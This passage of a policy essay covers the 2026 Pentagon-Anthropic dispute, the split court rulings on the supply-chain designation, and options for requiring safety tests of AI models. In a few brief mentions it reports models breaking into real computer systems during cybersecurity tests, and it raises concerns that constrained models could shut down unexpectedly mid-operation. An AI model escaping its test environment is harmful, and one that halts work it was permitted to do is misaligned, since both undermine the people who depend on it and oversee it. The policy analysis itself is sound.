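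Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the department would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency powers law, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the department would be treating the company as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other.

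Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition.

The department formally excluded Anthropic on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But on 4 March he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

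### Two courts and two answers

The department had used two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures on 26 March while she considered the case. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the exclusion under the other law. The two courts then reached opposite results.

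| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
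| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | The government-wide ban, the boycott by contractors and one designation are unlawful | The other designation stands |

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the department had installed it. By then the government was arguing instead that the company might secretly alter a future version. Lin doubted that officials believed this, partly because other agencies were working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model.

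The D.C. Circuit took the risk from future versions more seriously. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. The company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using the same model indefinitely. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

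Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion. She wrote that the law doesn't apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Supporters of the department thought the August ruling underrated a real problem. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of an important system. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in its unrelated commercial work.

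On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

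For now, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Civilian agencies can still buy it, and GSA expanded its deal with Anthropic in October.

### What the dispute shows about leverage

The government threatened Anthropic with far greater losses than the defence agreement was worth, and still didn't get the term it wanted. The company had given up revenue on policy grounds before, and says it lost several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

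Anthropic also kept growing. Its annualized sales rose from about $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks around the time of the dispute. According to Quartz, the number of customers paying it $1 million or more a year was soon more than double the February figure. Some consumers switched to Claude in sympathy, but most of the revenue growth came from businesses.

This doesn't prove that a lab can ignore the government, since Lin's order suspended most of the measures after a month. Before the order, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In September Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

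Anthropic didn't get its way either. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and the department has been replacing Claude with their models. A single lab is in a weak position if its rivals will accept the terms it refuses. But replacing Claude has taken months, and other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. News reports in April said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

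A testing requirement would probably meet less resistance than the "all lawful uses" term did. Labs already test their models, and a requirement on every vendor wouldn't give the least scrupulous one an advantage. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) also reports that in August technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep their federal business. If every leading lab refused a term, though, the department would have to drop it or do without the best models.

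The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't clearly allow officials to threaten a lab with a ban from defence work for refusing testing, because refusing a test isn't the same as manipulating a product so that it stops working. Such a threat would also be a bad idea. A funding condition is easier to defend in court when the company can decline it and lose only the money, and a company that fears a ban from all defence work can't really decline.

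### Federal land and power

A large data centre needs a lot of land and electricity, and labs often wait years for a grid connection. The government owns suitable sites and can speed up permits. These are among the few things it can offer that a rich company may struggle to buy elsewhere.

In January 2025, days before he left office, President Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to find federal sites for AI data centres and lease them to private developers. The developers would have to pay for construction and bring new clean power. The order also called for evaluations of the national-security implications of AI models developed there. This was effectively a funding condition, except that the government offered land instead of money.

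President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any data centre had opened under it. His replacement order also offers federal land and faster permits, but doesn't require evaluations. The Energy Department can still negotiate for evaluations when it signs leases for the four sites it chose that month.

A lease lasts for decades, so it could cover many generations of models. The company that builds a data centre often rents it to others, so the lease would have to require the builder to pass the testing duty on to any lab that trains a covered model there. It should also cover models that a lab trains partly on the site and finishes elsewhere, as the condition for invented award D does.

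Most large data centres are on private land, so a lab that dislikes the condition could train its models elsewhere and use the federal site to run finished models for customers. The condition would work best while power is scarce and the federal site offers a power connection much sooner than the alternatives.

### Rules for suppliers

An agency can also reach a company that takes no federal money by limiting which suppliers grantees may buy from. The White House tried this with synthetic DNA in April 2024. Under its framework, scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

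A supplier of synthetic DNA would compare each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms, and check that anyone ordering a risky sequence had a legitimate use for it. Screening would at first cover sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and the minimum would fall to 50 in October 2026. A supplier that didn't comply would lose its federally funded customers, even though it hadn't signed a federal award itself.

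The rule was due to bind grantees in spring 2025. On 5 May, President Trump issued an order that stopped the 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens and gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, a deadline they missed. The June 2026 open letter asking Congress to require screening suggests that the grant rule hadn't settled the matter.

A similar rule for AI could work in four steps:

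1. CAISI publishes a short set of tests for dangerous abilities.
2. Developers that want grantees' business run the tests, let CAISI repeat some of them, and publish the results.
3. CAISI keeps a public list of the models that have completed the process.
4. Grantees may use award money to pay only for models on the list.

The rule would need an exception for researchers who study the safety of unlisted models. It would also not cover open-weight models that grantees download for free, because it would apply only to purchases.

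A lab could receive more from sales to recipients of federal research money than from a typical award. The government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development. If recipients spent 1% of that on commercial AI models and split it equally among five labs, each would receive $400 million a year. That is four times the yearly value of Anthropic's defence agreement and about 2% of its annual sales at the March pace. The 1% is a guess, and actual spending may be much lower today.

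A lab sells much the same model to everyone, so its other customers would also learn about the model they use from tests done to satisfy grantees. But officials could use the list to punish a company they dislike. Lin held that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business. A supplier rule should therefore cover only purchases made with award money, and any developer that completes the tests should be listed whatever its score.

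### What already reaches the labs

The government has ways to examine frontier models without funding them, including CAISI's agreements with the large labs and the voluntary 30-day review under Executive Order 14409.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate, if officials define the covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short. The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model could be very good at designing biological viruses and still not be covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria are classified, so developers may not know in advance whether their models meet them.

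Even the full 30 days may be too short. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, by Rosen and O'Brien, includes a colleague's warning that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time labs gave them. O'Brien also wants the government to examine models that labs use internally and never release. A purchase contract can't easily require this, because the government isn't buying those models.

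One section of the order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval before a developer releases a model. This doesn't prevent an agency from using other legal powers to put a testing term in an award, though a lab's lawyers might cite the section to contest a hold on release. The government hasn't always relied on developers' consent either; the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities.

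On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a separate accord with the White House. They are SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among them. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
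|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls should help keep models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

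The accord covers more frontier labs than any federal award could, but it is voluntary and carries no penalty. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and give it very little to do, since the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The companies will also presumably choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that led to false reports in the Gujarat pollution study.

A funding condition could make part of the accord enforceable. Under invented award C, the defence department could require the company to share its auditor's report on the base model within 60 days of each new version, and withhold payment until it did. A signatory would find it hard to justify keeping the results from a customer paying $200 million, and the extra cost would be small because the company has already promised to hire the auditor.

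AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. These laws apply to labs whether or not they take public money.

### The bills in Congress

A federal statute could do the same nationwide. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026. It is drawn from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

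Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill under which duties increase with the size of the developer. These duties include model cards, risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, so its value depends partly on whether it is stronger than the state laws it would affect. A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

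Other proposals focus on particular duties. A House bill of 25 June would require frontier AI developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). This would inform the government but wouldn't by itself delay a release.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much tougher requirement in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. A lab that ignored the law for 200 days would owe at least $200 million, as much as it could earn from invented award C. But a lab with sales running at $19 billion a year takes in about $52 million a day, so the minimum daily fine would be only about 2% of its revenue.

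Congress has been slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing leaders that month for a vote on their AI bill.

Frontier labs can't escape a statute by refusing a contract, and a statute can cover models that they build entirely with private money. But an agency can add a term to its next award without waiting for Congress to pass a law, provided that its existing statutes support the term.

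### Are funding terms worth having anyway?

Supporters can argue that a funding condition would cover projects that most of the other measures miss. The accord covers six companies, the FRONTIER Act focuses on the largest developers, and Executive Order 14409 deals with cyber abilities. California's compute threshold is far above what invented award B could pay for. A university could therefore release a powerful biological model that none of these measures required it to test, and a funding condition may be the only practical way to require a test soon.

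Funding terms can also help create a profession of independent testers. Invented award B funds outside evaluation equivalent to one specialist's work for a year. Ten such awards over three years would fund about three full-time testers. That isn't many, but few people can test biological models, and the methods these testers develop would be useful to companies and regulators.

The terms might also influence the labs indirectly. Most biotechnology companies followed the NIH Guidelines without being legally bound by them, and GSA's clause for language models has given vendors some practice with government testing. A widely used federal test could become the one that customers, insurers or Congress expect everyone to use, but it could have little effect if the leading labs consider it too easy or out of date.

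The best argument against funding terms is that they bind the people who pose the least risk. Frontier labs have the most capable models and the most computing power, and their models were the ones that broke into real systems. A university team with a small grant may do all the paperwork while a company releases a far more dangerous model. Officials could also present strict grant terms as progress on AI safety and feel less pressure to pass a law that covers the labs.

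This objection is convincing for invented award A and for most general-purpose academic models, which are usually well behind the frontier. For invented award D, testers should be able to stop quickly if a comparison with the best downloadable models shows that the new model adds nothing.

The objection is much weaker for specialised biological models. A small team can build one that does things no chatbot can, and most of the riskiest tools in the 2025 RAND Europe index were fully open. The size of the developer is a poor guide to the danger of a project like invented award B.
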